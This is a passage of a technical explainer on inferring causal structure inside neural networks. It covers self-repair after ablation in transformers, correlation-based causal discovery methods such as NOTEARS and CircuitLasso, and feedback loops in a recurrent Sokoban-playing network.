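In the paper's examples, removing one attention layer made a later attention layer contribute much more. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less. Together, these responses offset about 70% of the drop in that logit in the middle layers, where compensation was strongest. Compensation explained the most variance in the changes at layer 23 of 32 (92%). On average, though, it was incomplete at every layer past 13.

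The name "Hydra" fits only some of these results, because at layer 23 almost all of the response came from MLPs lowering the top answer less, rather than from attention layers taking over. McGrath and colleagues describe these MLPs as having a negative-feedback effect, but the MLPs change the output, not the attention layers they counteract.

Wang's team suspected that self-repair comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. But the Chinchilla model was trained without dropout and still shows self-repair, so dropout can't be necessary.

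### Removing a component and freezing the rest

Suppose head H adds 3 to the logit of the right answer, and a later unit subtracts half of H's contribution, for a net effect of 1.5. Removing H also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 1.5 rather than 3. The drop is smaller because the later unit stops subtracting, not because another component takes over H's function.

If that unit is instead a backup that adds nothing while H is active and 1.5 when H is missing, removing H again lowers the logit by 1.5, this time from 3 to 1.5.

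The *freezing test* shows how much the later unit compensates. The researcher removes H again, but clamps the later unit at its value from the original run:

| Later unit | Original logit | H removed | H removed, later unit frozen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subtracts half of H | 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Backup | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |

In both cases, the drop grows from 1.5 to 3, so compensation accounts for the difference of 1.5. The test doesn't distinguish the two kinds of compensation. That requires checking the later unit's contribution in the original run, which is −1.5 in one case and 0 in the other. Gong and colleagues applied this test to GPT-2 small. After removing the name movers, they froze the backups at their original outputs, and the correct name's lead fell sharply.

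To check for feedback, the researcher has to push H instead and measure H itself, first with the later unit free and then with it frozen. In a forward pass, a push of 1 raises H's contribution to 4 in both cases. If the later unit's subtraction also affected H, as it might in a recurrent network, H's contribution would reach 4 only with that unit frozen. So freezing the unit changes only the output when there is compensation, but also changes H when there is feedback.

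To measure H's importance, it's better to freeze only the components suspected of compensating than to freeze every later component, because some later components may pass H's signal on. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers have large total effects but almost no direct effect, so freezing everything after such a layer would make it look useless.

### Ranking components by ablation

Suppose another head, K, adds 2 to the logit and no later unit responds to it. K ranks above H by ablation, because removing K lowers the logit by 2 and removing H lowers it by 1.5, but H ranks above K by direct effect. The ablation ranking shows which single removal does more damage, and the direct-effect ranking shows which head writes more of the answer in the intact network. Neither gives a causal order. A head can have a large ablation effect because it comes early and many components depend on it,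 or because it comes late and nothing after it can compensate.

Rankings of attention heads also depend on the direction of patching. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) ranked heads by the effect of replacing a head's original value and by the effect of restoring it. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the prompts differ by one word, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.996. For the task with Mary and John in GPT-2 medium, where the prompts differed more, the correlation was as low as 0.15.

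Scores for single heads also can't be added up. In GPT-2 small, patching the 26 heads of the known circuit for this task lowered the right name's lead by about 4.7, but patching all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Patching the other 118 heads therefore raised the lead when the circuit was already patched.

### Repair by rescaling

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single heads while models processed ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to that logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

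"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" reports self-repair in the later layers of many models after a single attention head is ablated, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the ablated head's direct effect, so removing a head that had been helping made the prediction better.

Part of the compensation comes from normalization rather than from any head or neuron. Before computing the logits, the network divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so everything that remains gets slightly larger. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to the right token's logit of 15, and removing the head scales up the rest by 2%. The new logit is 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, so the drop is 0.21 instead of 0.5.

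Rushing and Nanda estimate that such rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider the figure rough. A freezing test that does not also freeze the rescaling will therefore still show some self-repair. Much of the rest came from a few neurons in the last MLP layer, many of which had been counteracting the head before the ablation. The neurons responsible varied between prompts, and Rushing and Nanda doubt that self-repair has a single explanation.

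### The counterweight account

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that later units already respond to the removed component in the intact model, and that ablation only makes this response visible. Because a single ablation can't distinguish a unit that switches on after a loss from one that always responds in proportion to its input, they varied the size of the intervention.

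Ahmad and colleagues had four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, judge whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, they identified a *core* of one or two neurons that account for much of the verdict. Replacing the core's values with those from the partner statement reduced the right verdict's lead over the wrong one by 53 to 57%.

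They then set the core to a range of values, which they describe by a *dose* λ. A dose of +1 is the core's original value, −1 is its value on the partner statement, and 0 is the midpoint. At each dose, they measured a later unit's contribution E, which is how much the lead for the right verdict falls when that unit gets its value from the partner statement. They propose that

E(λ) = own + γλ

where "own" is a constant and γ is the unit's response to the core. If γ is negative, the unit contributes more to the right verdict as the core's signal weakens, and they call it a *counterweight*. If γ is positive, the unit is a *relay*.

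Any ablation of the core also has a dose. If it sets a neuron to v, the dose is

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

where m is the midpoint between the neuron's values on the two statements, and Δ is the partner's value minus the original. For a made-up neuron with a value of 5 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, the usual ablations give these doses:

| Ablation | Value set | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
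| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 0 | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Mean | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Resample from a true statement | 5 | +1 | −1 |
| Resample from a false statement | 1 | −1 | +1 |

Zero ablation more than reverses this neuron's signal on the true statement and strengthens it on the false one. Mean ablation removes the signal here, but when the two values are close together, a slightly different mean gives a large dose. In the actual data, doses reached a magnitude of 5.1. Resampling from a balanced set of statements either changes almost nothing or swaps the signal. The account therefore predicts that self-repair will vary with the ablation method, the prompt and the random draw, which could explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda found.

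Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later units whose output weights favour or suppress words about truth and falsity. Of these, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero; 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ±½ with a typical error of 9% of a unit's range. Beyond −1, the responses levelled off. One Gemma neuron contributed −2.1 in the intact model and as much as +3.9 after the core's signal had been reversed and amplified. This neuron was already opposing the verdict in the intact model, though an experimenter who saw only the second figure might call it a backup.

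They also tested the name task in GPT-2 small, using two of the name movers as the core. Seven of the ten later heads in the known circuit followed the law, all as counterweights. Head 7 in layer 10 was the strongest, with a slope of −0.89, compared with −0.13 for the next. *Copy Suppression* (2023) had already found that this head and another that suppresses the right name account for 39% of the self-repair after the name movers are removed.

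This is good evidence that released opposition is a large part of self-repair, and the late MLPs in the Chinchilla model also support it. But it doesn't show that self-repair has only one explanation. The true/false units were selected for their vocabulary, and the other test covers one small circuit. In the main experiment, a curve also predicted the held-out doses better than a straight line, though the curvature was small.

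A negative slope also doesn't prove that a unit opposes H. A backup that contributed 1.5 − H/2 would add nothing when H is 3 and 1.5 when H is 0, so it would have the same slope as the unit that subtracts half of H. The dose experiment can show that a response is gradual, but finding out whether the unit was working against H requires measuring its contribution in the intact model. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out units that respond only after an ablation.

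Gong and colleagues interpret the backups in GPT-2 small as dormant. Their method ranks heads by how much the effect of ablating each one grows once the name movers are removed. It identified the eight known backups with a score of 0.941, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best standard method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the score fell to 0.40, so the response is specific to the name movers. But a backup that responds gradually could produce the same growth as one that switches on, so this result doesn't show which kind these backups are.

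### Finding circuits when components interact

In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) build the freezing test into the search for circuits. On the name task, ordinary ablation gave the name movers an effect of only 0.14, compared with 0.74 for the backups. When they averaged over runs with various sets of later components frozen, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

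Testing every combination of components is impossible in a large model, so the JuntaLearner method learns which combinations to test. It gives each attention head an adjustable score and repeatedly draws sets of heads, favouring heads with high scores. It patches each set, optionally freezes some later heads, and raises the scores of heads whose sets have large effects. The sets shrink during training, for example from 20 heads to 10, 6, 3 and finally 1 in GPT-2 small. The large sets can contain both a head and its backup, and the smaller sets that follow help separate their contributions. The method then ranks the heads using the score adjustments recorded during training.

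The comparison of rankings covered five tasks in each of three models. It measured the performance lost by patching the top-ranked heads, the performance kept after patching everything else, and the first measure minus the damage to other tasks. All three measures give extra weight to small circuits. With one setting per model, JuntaLearner averaged 0.65, 0.59 and 0.48. Ranking heads by patching them one at a time gave nearly the same averages of 0.64, 0.59 and 0.47. Choosing the best setting for each task and measure raised JuntaLearner's averages to 0.67, 0.61 and 0.54, but this choice favours the method. Its clearer advantage is speed on the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B, where training took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for patching each head.

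Freezing contributed little to these scores. None of the three standard settings used it, and freezing all eligible later heads lowered every measure in GPT-2 small and Llama. In Qwen3 1.7B, it improved only the measure that accounts for damage to other tasks. One likely reason is that the remaining heads can compensate in all three measures. A head may have a large effect when its backups are frozen but a small one when they are free, so a ranking that correctly identifies the name movers as the main source of the answer can still be a poor guide to which heads to remove.

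## Inferring direction from correlations

Interventions take a lot of compute when there are many features to test, so some researchers record activations on many prompts and try to infer which features affect which from the correlations among their activations. A correlation has no direction, so inferring the direction of an effect requires a further assumption.

### Several graphs for one set of correlations

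Suppose that A and C correlate, but are unrelated among cases with the same value of B. Three graphs predict this:

A → B → C

A ← B ← C

A ← B → C

Graphs that imply the same independences form a *Markov equivalence class*, and independence tests can't distinguish between them. The graph A → B ← C is in a different class from the chain A → B → C, because it implies that A and C are unrelated overall but related among cases with the same B. A method based on independences can therefore determine the direction of both arrows in A → B ← C, but not of those in the chain. If the only variables are two correlated ones, it can't determine the direction between them.

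Even finding the right class requires the two assumptions from the earlier four-variable example: that there are no hidden common causes, and that no effects happen to cancel. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, note that nobody can test the second one. (A DAG is a directed acyclic graph.)

They also list stronger assumptions that determine the whole graph. If effects are linear, it's enough for the noise to be non-Gaussian, or to be Gaussian with the same variance for every variable. If effects are nonlinear, almost any additive noise is enough. In the non-Gaussian and nonlinear cases, the direction can be identified because the part of an effect that its cause doesn't explain is independent of the cause, while fitting the arrow backwards usually leaves a remainder that depends on the supposed cause.

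A forward pass contains no such noise. Suppose B = A², and A is 0, 1 and 2 on three prompts. The best-fitting line is 2A − 1/3, which leaves errors of 1/3, −2/3 and 1/3. A completely determines these errors, even though they might look like noise. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, acknowledge that their own method has this problem. They also expect hidden common causes, both because the residual stream carries contributions from components outside the graph and because sparse autoencoders don't reproduce activations perfectly.

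### The acyclicity penalty

There are far too many possible graphs to try one by one. In 2018, Xun Zheng and colleagues replaced this search with a smooth optimisation problem, in a method called NOTEARS. Ng, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *Structure Learning with Continuous Optimization*, state it roughly as follows. Let X be a table with n observations of d variables, and let B contain the direct effect of each variable on each other one. Find the B that minimises

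‖X − XB‖² / 2n

subject to

h(B) = trace(exp(B ∘ B)) − d = 0

The first expression is the squared error from predicting every variable from its causes. A penalty on the size of the weights usually removes weak arrows.

The function h is 0 exactly when there are no cycles. B ∘ B is B with every weight squared, and the exponential of a matrix M is I + M + M²/2 + M³/6 + …. The diagonal of M³, for example, adds up the products of weights along all three-arrow routes that return to their starting point. Squared weights can't be negative, so these products can't cancel. Subtracting d removes the contribution of I, which leaves only the contributions from cycles.

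For the earlier loop with effects of 0.5 and 0.8, h is about 0.16, and deleting either arrow makes it 0. So a method with this constraint can't discover feedback, because the constraint rules out loops.

### Sorting by variance

When the constraint forces a choice between two opposite arrows, the choice can depend on the units of measurement. Suppose A has a variance of 1, and B is A plus noise with a variance of 1, so B has a variance of 2. A variable without causes contributes its whole variance to the squared error. The graph A → B has an error of 1 + 1 = 2, and the graph B → A has an error of 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, so minimizing the error selects the correct graph.

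Recording A in units a tenth of the size makes its variance 100. The error is then 101 for A → B and 52 for B → A, so the method reverses the arrow, although the system has not changed. Reisach and colleagues show that with two variables, the arrow from the lower-variance variable to the higher-variance one always has the smaller error. Given the loop with effects of 0.5 and 0.8, NOTEARS would return only x → y, because y has the higher variance.

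NOTEARS and similar methods had done remarkably well on simulated data. Reisach and colleagues attribute this largely to the simulations, in which variance tends to increase along the causal order because each variable adds its own noise to the variation it receives from its causes. *Varsortability* is their term for the share of directed paths that lead from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one. It averaged more than 0.94 in their simulations, and a value of 0.5 would mean that variance gives no information about causal order.

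To show how much this helps, they wrote a baseline called *sortnregress*, which sorts the variables by variance and then regresses each one on those before it. It matched NOTEARS, which did far worse when they rescaled every variable to a variance of 1. On the protein data that Mooij and Heskes reanalysed, varsortability was only 0.57. In *Unsuitability of NOTEARS for Causal Graph Discovery*, Kaiser and Sipos (2021) likewise found that NOTEARS favours arrows towards variables with larger variances, and that the direction is partly random when the variances are about equal.

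Ng and colleagues dispute the explanation. They give a counterexample with three variables:

A = noise with variance 0.5

B = 0.5A + noise with variance 1

C = A + 0.5B + noise with variance 0.5

The variances increase from A to B to C, so sorting by variance gives the correct order. But the true graph has a total error of 2, and a graph with the arrow between B and C reversed has an error of 1.92, so NOTEARS gets that arrow wrong.

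They think rescaling does harm mainly because it makes the noise variances unequal, which violates an assumption behind the squared error. In simulated graphs with 50 variables, the largest noise variance after rescaling was about 2,079 times the smallest. This correction is plausible, but either way the arrows are unreliable unless the data come in the right units. *Standardizing Structural Causal Models* (2024) also finds that NOTEARS does best on unstandardised data.

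A different score can remove the dependence on units. *Markov Equivalence and Consistency in Differentiable Structure Learning* (2024) proves that a likelihood-based score gives the same graphs at any scale, provided the algorithm finds the best solution. But this score can't determine direction when both arrows fit equally well, as in the earlier Gaussian loop.

The scale of a sparse autoencoder's features is partly arbitrary. Doubling a feature's score and halving its direction vector leaves the reconstructed activations unchanged but makes the score's variance four times as large. A causal order inferred from variances could therefore be a by-product of the autoencoder's training.

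### Causal Concept Graphs

Meherab and colleagues use this kind of optimisation to study which concepts drive which others while GPT-2 Medium processes reasoning questions. They took 300 prompts from each of three question sets, called ARC-Challenge, StrategyQA and LogiQA. For each prompt, they averaged the layer-12 residual stream over all tokens and ran the average through their sparse autoencoder. They then fitted a linear model with an acyclicity penalty to the 64 features that were active most often, separately for each question set. (They attribute the penalty to a later method, DAGMA, but the formula is the one from NOTEARS.)

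By the rule of reach, arrows between layer-12 features can't represent influence within a forward pass, even after averaging over tokens. At most, the arrows summarise which features occur on the same prompts.

The main evidence for the graphs is the *Causal Fidelity Score*, which averages 5.65 for features selected with the graph and 1.03 for random ones. To compute it, Meherab and colleagues set a feature to zero and measure the change in the features its arrows point to. They calculate the changed values with the fitted linear model and do not run GPT-2 with the feature removed.

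The linear model predicts feature j as a sum of all the features' activations, each multiplied by a weight. Let cᵢ be the activation of feature i on a prompt and Wᵢⱼ its weight for feature j. Setting cᵢ to 0 changes the prediction by cᵢWᵢⱼ. Adding this up over the prompts and averaging over the features that i points to gives

Δᵢ = (total activation of feature i) × (average weight of its outgoing arrows)

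Both factors are already known from the recorded activations and the fitted graph, so setting the feature to zero provides no new evidence.

The score pairs the 20 features that have the most outgoing arrows with 20 random features. For each pair, it divides the top feature's Δ by the random feature's Δ and caps the ratio at 10, then averages the results. A random feature without outgoing arrows has a Δ of 0, which the formula replaces with 0.001, so its pair will usually reach the cap. Meherab and colleagues report that many pairs do. They therefore call 5.65 a lower bound, and suggest choosing random features only from those with outgoing arrows. That would be fairer, but it would still compare numbers within the fitted model.

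The other baselines don't help much. Choosing features by activation size scored 2.48, and choosing them by variance scored 3.38. Neither method selects for outgoing arrows, which the score requires, so both would be expected to do worse than a method that does. Oddly, the random baseline is 1.032, with a standard deviation of 0.034, on all three question sets, although each set has its own graph.

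Without the acyclicity penalty, the score fell to 4.2. Meherab and colleagues take this as a sign that the penalty helps recover a plausible causal order, but the penalty can raise the score whether or not the direction is correct. Suppose there are only two features, A and B, which correlate and are equally active. With the penalty, the fit might keep only A → B, so that A has an effect, B has none, and the ratio reaches 10. If the fit keeps only B → A, the ratio of B to A reaches 10 instead. Without the penalty, the fit can keep both arrows, and the ratio is about 1.

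It's also unclear whether the graphs are acyclic. Their values of h are between 0.00051 and 0.00057, which Meherab and colleagues treat as zero. Two opposite arrows with weights of 0.15 would alone give an h of about 0.0005, and the score counts every arrow with a weight above 0.01.

The order could also come from differences in variance between the features, since the paper doesn't mention standardising them. A quick check would be to sort the 64 features by variance and count the arrows that run from lower to higher variance.

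Meherab and colleagues acknowledge several limitations themselves:

- The model is linear, while a transformer's computation is highly nonlinear.
- The features come from one layer, although reasoning probably involves several.
- They tested only GPT-2 Medium.
- Their baselines are simplified versions of existing methods.
- A bug affected their test of one part of the autoencoder's training.

They also warn that the graphs are only partial evidence about what a model does. Testing whether feature i influences feature j would require pushing GPT-2's activations along i's direction at layer 12 and measuring j in a later layer, with controls for overlapping directions.

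### Taking direction from the layers

CircuitLasso, a method by Yin and colleagues, takes the direction of influence from the order of locations in the network instead of learning it. It regresses the activations at each location on activations at earlier locations, with weights from later locations to earlier ones fixed at zero from the start. A penalty on the total size of the weights sets most of the others to zero, and the remaining ones become arrows. For autoencoder features, the method regresses each layer's features on those of an earlier layer.

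They argue that the criticism by Reisach and colleagues doesn't apply, because acyclicity here is a property of the architecture rather than something the method infers from data. This is correct, since rescaling the activations can't reverse an arrow whose direction isn't inferred from them.

CircuitLasso still infers from correlations which arrows exist. In the earlier made-up network, where A and B were both copied from a French signal in the embedding, it could draw an arrow from A to B although A had no effect on B. Adding the embedding to the model wouldn't necessarily help, because its French signal always equals A, so a regression can't separate the two. Yin and colleagues say their penalty filters out weak dependencies, including those from missing causes, but it wouldn't filter out a strong one like this.

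Token order restricts influence too, since information can't travel from a later token to an earlier one. Yin and colleagues average activations over the tokens of each prompt, which discards their positions. Suppose a layer-8 feature responds to the last word of a sentence and a layer-9 feature responds to the first word. The two can correlate across sentences, and the method can then draw an arrow between them, even though the layer-8 feature can't influence the layer-9 feature.

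To check the arrows, Yin and colleagues used InterpBench, a collection of 86 transformers with known circuits. They tested 16 of its synthetic tasks and the name task with Mary and John. They compared CircuitLasso with two versions of edge attribution patching, a method that uses gradients to estimate the effects of interventions on individual connections. An error is a missing arrow or an extra one:

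| Method | Errors per task | Seconds per task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Edge attribution patching (EAP) | 3.61 | 33.7 |
| EAP with integrated gradients | 2.98 | 49.1 |
| CircuitLasso, linear | 3.16 | 16.3 |
| CircuitLasso, nonlinear | 2.84 | about 60 |

The linear version is therefore nearly as accurate as the better version of attribution patching, an intervention-based method, and takes a third of the time. But neither method recovers most of the arrows in the 16 synthetic circuits, which have only 3.3 arrows on average. Linear CircuitLasso missed 1.9 of them, more than half, and added 0.4 false ones. An empty graph would have had fewer errors on three of the 16 tasks. The better version of attribution patching missed 1.65 arrows, or about half.

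The benchmark also doesn't test whether correlations can reveal direction, because CircuitLasso takes its directions from the order of computation.

Yin and colleagues also applied CircuitLasso to GPT-2 small, using 8,551 sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One path runs from a feature for eating in layer 8 to a feature for hunger in layer 9. They call this path anti-causal, because people usually get hungry before they eat. But a network can compute a representation of hunger from the word "ate", so the order of its features doesn't have to match the order of events in the world.

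Another arrow goes from a hunger feature in layer 11 to a feature for words ending in "-self" in layer 12. Yin and colleagues consider this connection spurious and suspect that the two kinds of words often appear in the same training sentences. They also warn against reading the weights as exact causal effects, and note that their constraint doesn't cover architectures with feedback inside a layer.

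### An order found in stories

*Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (Chen, Liu and Wang, 2026) presents CREATOR, a method intended to recover hidden variables and their causal order at the same time. The method assumes that the observed data are a linear mixture of the hidden variables, that these variables affect one another linearly, and that their noise terms are independent and non-Gaussian. It also needs data from several environments that have the same causal graph but differ in the strengths of the effects.

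CREATOR looks for a combination of the observations that is independent of what remains of the data after its influence is subtracted. Under the assumptions, this combination is a hidden variable that none of the others cause. The method removes that variable's influence and searches again. It therefore finds the variables in causal order, and a further step deletes unnecessary arrows.

As a case study, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 and DeepSeek write 900 stories in each of three styles: news, fairy tales and plain text. Every story had a background, a condition and an ending. They ran the stories through six other language models, recorded the final hidden states, and reduced these to 30 dimensions with random projections. They expected, "by common sense", that the background would affect the condition and both would affect the ending.

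CREATOR recovered 15 of the 18 arrows across the six models, including all three arrows in three of them. An earlier method, LiNGCReL, recovered eight. CREATOR doesn't label the variables it finds, so Chen and colleagues matched them to the parts of the story by testing how well a neural network could predict each one from the story's keywords. They identified the background first, reasoning that it isn't mixed with the other two variables. This already assumes that the background comes first in the causal order, which makes CREATOR's success less impressive than it sounds.

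Even if the order is right, it probably describes the text rather than the models' internals, because the variation CREATOR uses comes from differences between the stories. A story that begins with a drought is more likely to end with rain or a failed harvest, whichever model processes it. The readings also all come from the models' final hidden states, so they can't affect one another within the forward pass.

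One could test this by running the stories through networks with random weights. If CREATOR found the same order in those networks, the order couldn't have come from anything the models had learned. Another test would use stories that open with the ending. Chen and colleagues present the study only as a proof of concept and ask for a broader evaluation.

### Granger causality and transfer entropy

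When variables change over time, researchers can use prediction to look for direction. X *Granger-causes* Y if the past of X helps predict the next value of Y better than the past of Y does alone. *Transfer entropy* measures this improvement in bits:

TE(X → Y) = H(next Y | past Y) − H(next Y | past Y, past X)

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The calculation for Y → X is separate, so both values can be positive. Unlike the acyclic methods, transfer entropy can therefore indicate influence in both directions.

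It does badly when causes work only in combination. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami (2019), in *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?*, calculated it for all rules that compute a binary variable Z from two binary inputs. In some networks, one of the inputs was Z's own previous value, which creates feedback. AND gives 1 if both inputs are 1, and XOR gives 1 if exactly one is. With inputs that are equally likely to be 0 or 1, the results in bits are:

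| Next Z | Entropy of next Z | Credited to Y | Credited to the other input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X AND Y | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| X XOR Y | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Z AND Y | 0.81 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| Z XOR Y | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the second row, X and Y together determine Z completely, but neither alone provides any information about it, so transfer entropy misses both causes. In the last row, it attributes all the influence on Z's next value to Y. A researcher would therefore conclude that Z's own past has no influence, although it matters just as much as Y.

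Tehrani-Saleh and Adami then tested transfer entropy on small networks of 16 binary neurons that they had evolved in simulations to detect motion or locate sounds. They used each network's connections and logic to estimate which neurons influence which others. Counting every transfer entropy value above zero as a link identified 69.8% of the true links in the motion detectors and 80.9% in the sound locators.

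Most pairs of neurons have no link, so even false-alarm rates of 6.4% and 15.0% produced many false links. The motion detectors averaged 13.1 correct links and 15.2 false ones, and the sound locators averaged 21.5 and 34.4. More than half of the reported links were false. Some ran opposite to the only possible direction of influence, which can happen when a repeating signal creates accidental correlations.

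The conditions were favourable because the neurons had no noise, the researchers recorded all of them on every possible input, and one time step of history was enough.

Lu, Tabassum and colleagues (2023), in *Attention for Causal Relationship Discovery from Biological Neural Dynamics*, tested Granger causality on 160 simulated networks of 5 to 40 neurons, comparing a standard linear method with a transformer trained to predict the neurons' activity. The transformer's attention weights served as estimates of the connections. Each directed connection was drawn independently, so many pairs of neurons influenced each other, including an expected 64% of pairs at the highest connection probability, 0.8. The two methods did about equally well with 5 or 10 neurons, and the transformer did clearly better with 20 or 40. But the accuracy measure covers all connections together, so it doesn't show how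 well either method detects feedback between a particular pair.

Applying these measures to a language model's activations would require choosing what counts as time. If layers are the time steps, the residual stream at all positions after one layer fully determines the next layer. If we conditioned on all of it, no feature could add any information, so every transfer entropy would be 0. Conditioning only on the past of the two features would avoid this, but wouldn't control for their common causes.

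Token positions are a more natural choice of time steps, but patterns in the text can then make one feature appear to influence another. Suppose one layer-12 feature responds to opening brackets and another to closing brackets. An opening bracket makes a later closing bracket more likely, so the first feature's past activations help predict the second feature. Transfer entropy would indicate an influence from the first to the second, even though neither can affect the other while the model reads a given text.

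## Feedback in recurrent and looped networks

In a *recurrent network*, a layer's state at one step becomes part of its input at the next, and the weights are the same at every step. One component can therefore influence another, which can influence it in return a step later. The architecture permits such loops, but researchers still have to find out whether they affect the network's output.

### Unrolling over steps

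Take a network with three layers, in which the last layer feeds back into the first. Let h(d, n) be the state of layer d at step n:

h(1, n) = f₁( input, h(3, n−1), h(1, n−1) )

h(2, n) = f₂( input, h(1, n), h(2, n−1) )

h(3, n) = f₃( input, h(2, n), h(3, n−1) )

In a recurrent or looped network, layer 3 can't affect layer 1 at the same step, but it can at the next, so the graph unrolled over steps has no cycles. Because of this feedback, it is informative to run a reverse test between two layers, in which the researcher changes the supposed effect and checks whether the supposed cause changes, as long as the researcher measures the supposed cause at a later step than the intervention.

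Shared weights also weaken the sceptic's argument that A4 and A8 might be different quantities with the same name, because a recurrent network uses the same equation to compute a component at every step. The component may still represent different things at different steps.

An intervention can last for one step or for all of them. In the earlier linear loop, a brief push always faded. Loops with limits on their values can behave differently. Suppose A and B represent two rival plans that suppress each other:

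new A = 2A − B

new B = 2B − A

After each update, any value below 0 becomes 0 and any value above 1 becomes 1. From A = 0.6 and B = 0.5, the values go to 0.7 and 0.4, then to 1 and 0.1, then to 1 and 0, where they stay. Pushes on B, added after the limits, have these effects:

| Push on B | Result |
| --- | --- |
| 0.2 at the start, once | B wins |
| 0.6 after A has won, once | B falls back to 0 within two steps |
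| 0.6 after A has won, at every step | B wins within four steps and stays at 1 when the push ends |

A researcher who tried only the second push might conclude that B has no influence on A.

After a one-step clamp on A, the network computes A from its usual causes again, so A's later values can show feedback. Clamping A at every step cuts the loop, as the clamps did in the earlier linear example.

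### A network that plays Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a recurrent network that plays Sokoban well without a built-in planner. The network has the wiring shown above and runs three steps, called ticks, before each move. Each layer has 32 channels, each a grid with one value per square of the board.

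*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that the network solves more levels if it receives the opening position several times before it has to move, with a gain of 4.7% for six of these "thinking steps". Since the input is the same each time, the gain has to come from the recurrent state, but this result doesn't show which parts of the state influence which.

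Taufeeque and colleagues trained linear probes on the network's activations to predict the direction in which a box would leave each square. These predictions were more than 90% accurate up to 50 steps ahead. They then changed the activations just enough to make the probe predict a different direction. The box followed the new direction in 49.3% of cases. The figure was 82.5% when it was enough for any one of the three alternative directions to work, excluding moves that would obviously ruin the level. The same kind of edit to the player's own planned direction worked in only 7.1% of cases by the first measure and 20.7% by the second.

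When the researchers stopped forcing a bad plan, the network usually formed a better one and followed it. They suspect this happened partly because they had edited the activations for only one square, and the activations for other squares still conflicted with the edit. If so, the unedited activations helped restore the plan through the recurrent connections. But every layer also receives the board at every tick, so the network could have rebuilt the plan from the input. Recovery after an intervention is therefore weak evidence of feedback.

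### Loops in the Sokoban network's weights

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that many individual channels represent the plan, so probes were unnecessary. For example, one channel is active on the squares from which a box will later move right. They call 59 of the 96 channels *path channels*. The other 37 mostly hold short-term information or have no clear meaning.

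They tested the path channels by erasing what each channel had stored from earlier and letting the network recompute its value. The channel could still respond to the current board but couldn't carry a plan from one move to the next. Doing this to the 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random set of 37 path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels. The stored plan matters, but erasing many channels together doesn't separate a channel's effect on itself from loops that pass through other channels.

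The 2025 study bases most of its account of how plans form on the weights. A *kernel* is a small grid of weights that connects one channel to another, or to itself, in the same way at every square. Suppose a box should go right from square 4. The input activates the "right" channel there, and a forward *plan extension kernel* activates it at square 5, then at square 6, and so on. A backward kernel extends the path from the target towards the box. Weaker kernels connect channels for different directions, so the path can turn. The search starts from both ends, and neighbouring squares on a path can influence each other. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar kernels in four other networks they had trained separately.

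They also changed the strength of this recurrence. On boards much larger than the 10 × 10 ones used in training, a path's activation died out before it reached its destination. Multiplying the weights that update the hidden state by 1.2 let the network solve a zigzag level at up to 25 × 25 squares, up from 15 × 15. With a factor of 1.4, the plan on one 40 × 40 level got stuck in a loop, and activations elsewhere became chaotic. (The main text gives 1.4 as the factor that solves a level of this size, while the appendix gives 1.2.) The strength of the recurrent weights therefore matters, though the change affected many connections at once.

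The best evidence of a complete loop comes from backtracking. On one level, the search from the target passed a junction, turned a corner and hit a wall. The wall square became negative, and the kernels carried the negative value back along the path to the junction. The activation there fell, and another route replaced the blocked one. So the junction's activation affected activations further along the path, which in turn reduced it.

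When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the values at the wall to be positive, the network didn't backtrack, and its plan ran through the wall. They repeated the intervention on cases from 512 levels in which part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative square. It prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases for channels that store distant moves and in 48.9% for channels that store moves in the near future. They note that negative values in the near-future channels also have other functions. The intervention tests the return half of the loop. The evidence for the outward half, from the junction to the wall, comes from the weights and recorded activations.

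The weights also contain mutual suppression like that between A and B. At each square, the near-future channels for different directions inhibit one another, so a small initial advantage grows until one direction dominates. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two equally good routes and set the connections between the "down" and "right" channels to zero. Both routes then stayed active, which shows that the connections are needed to choose between the routes on that level. But the intervention removed both directions of influence at once, so the evidence that the suppression is mutual comes from the weights. Removing each influence separately would have tested whether it is. Most of the separately trained networks had the same pattern of weights.

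This finding revises the researchers' view from 2024, when they found no mechanism for comparing rival plans and concluded, with low confidence, that the network didn't compare them.

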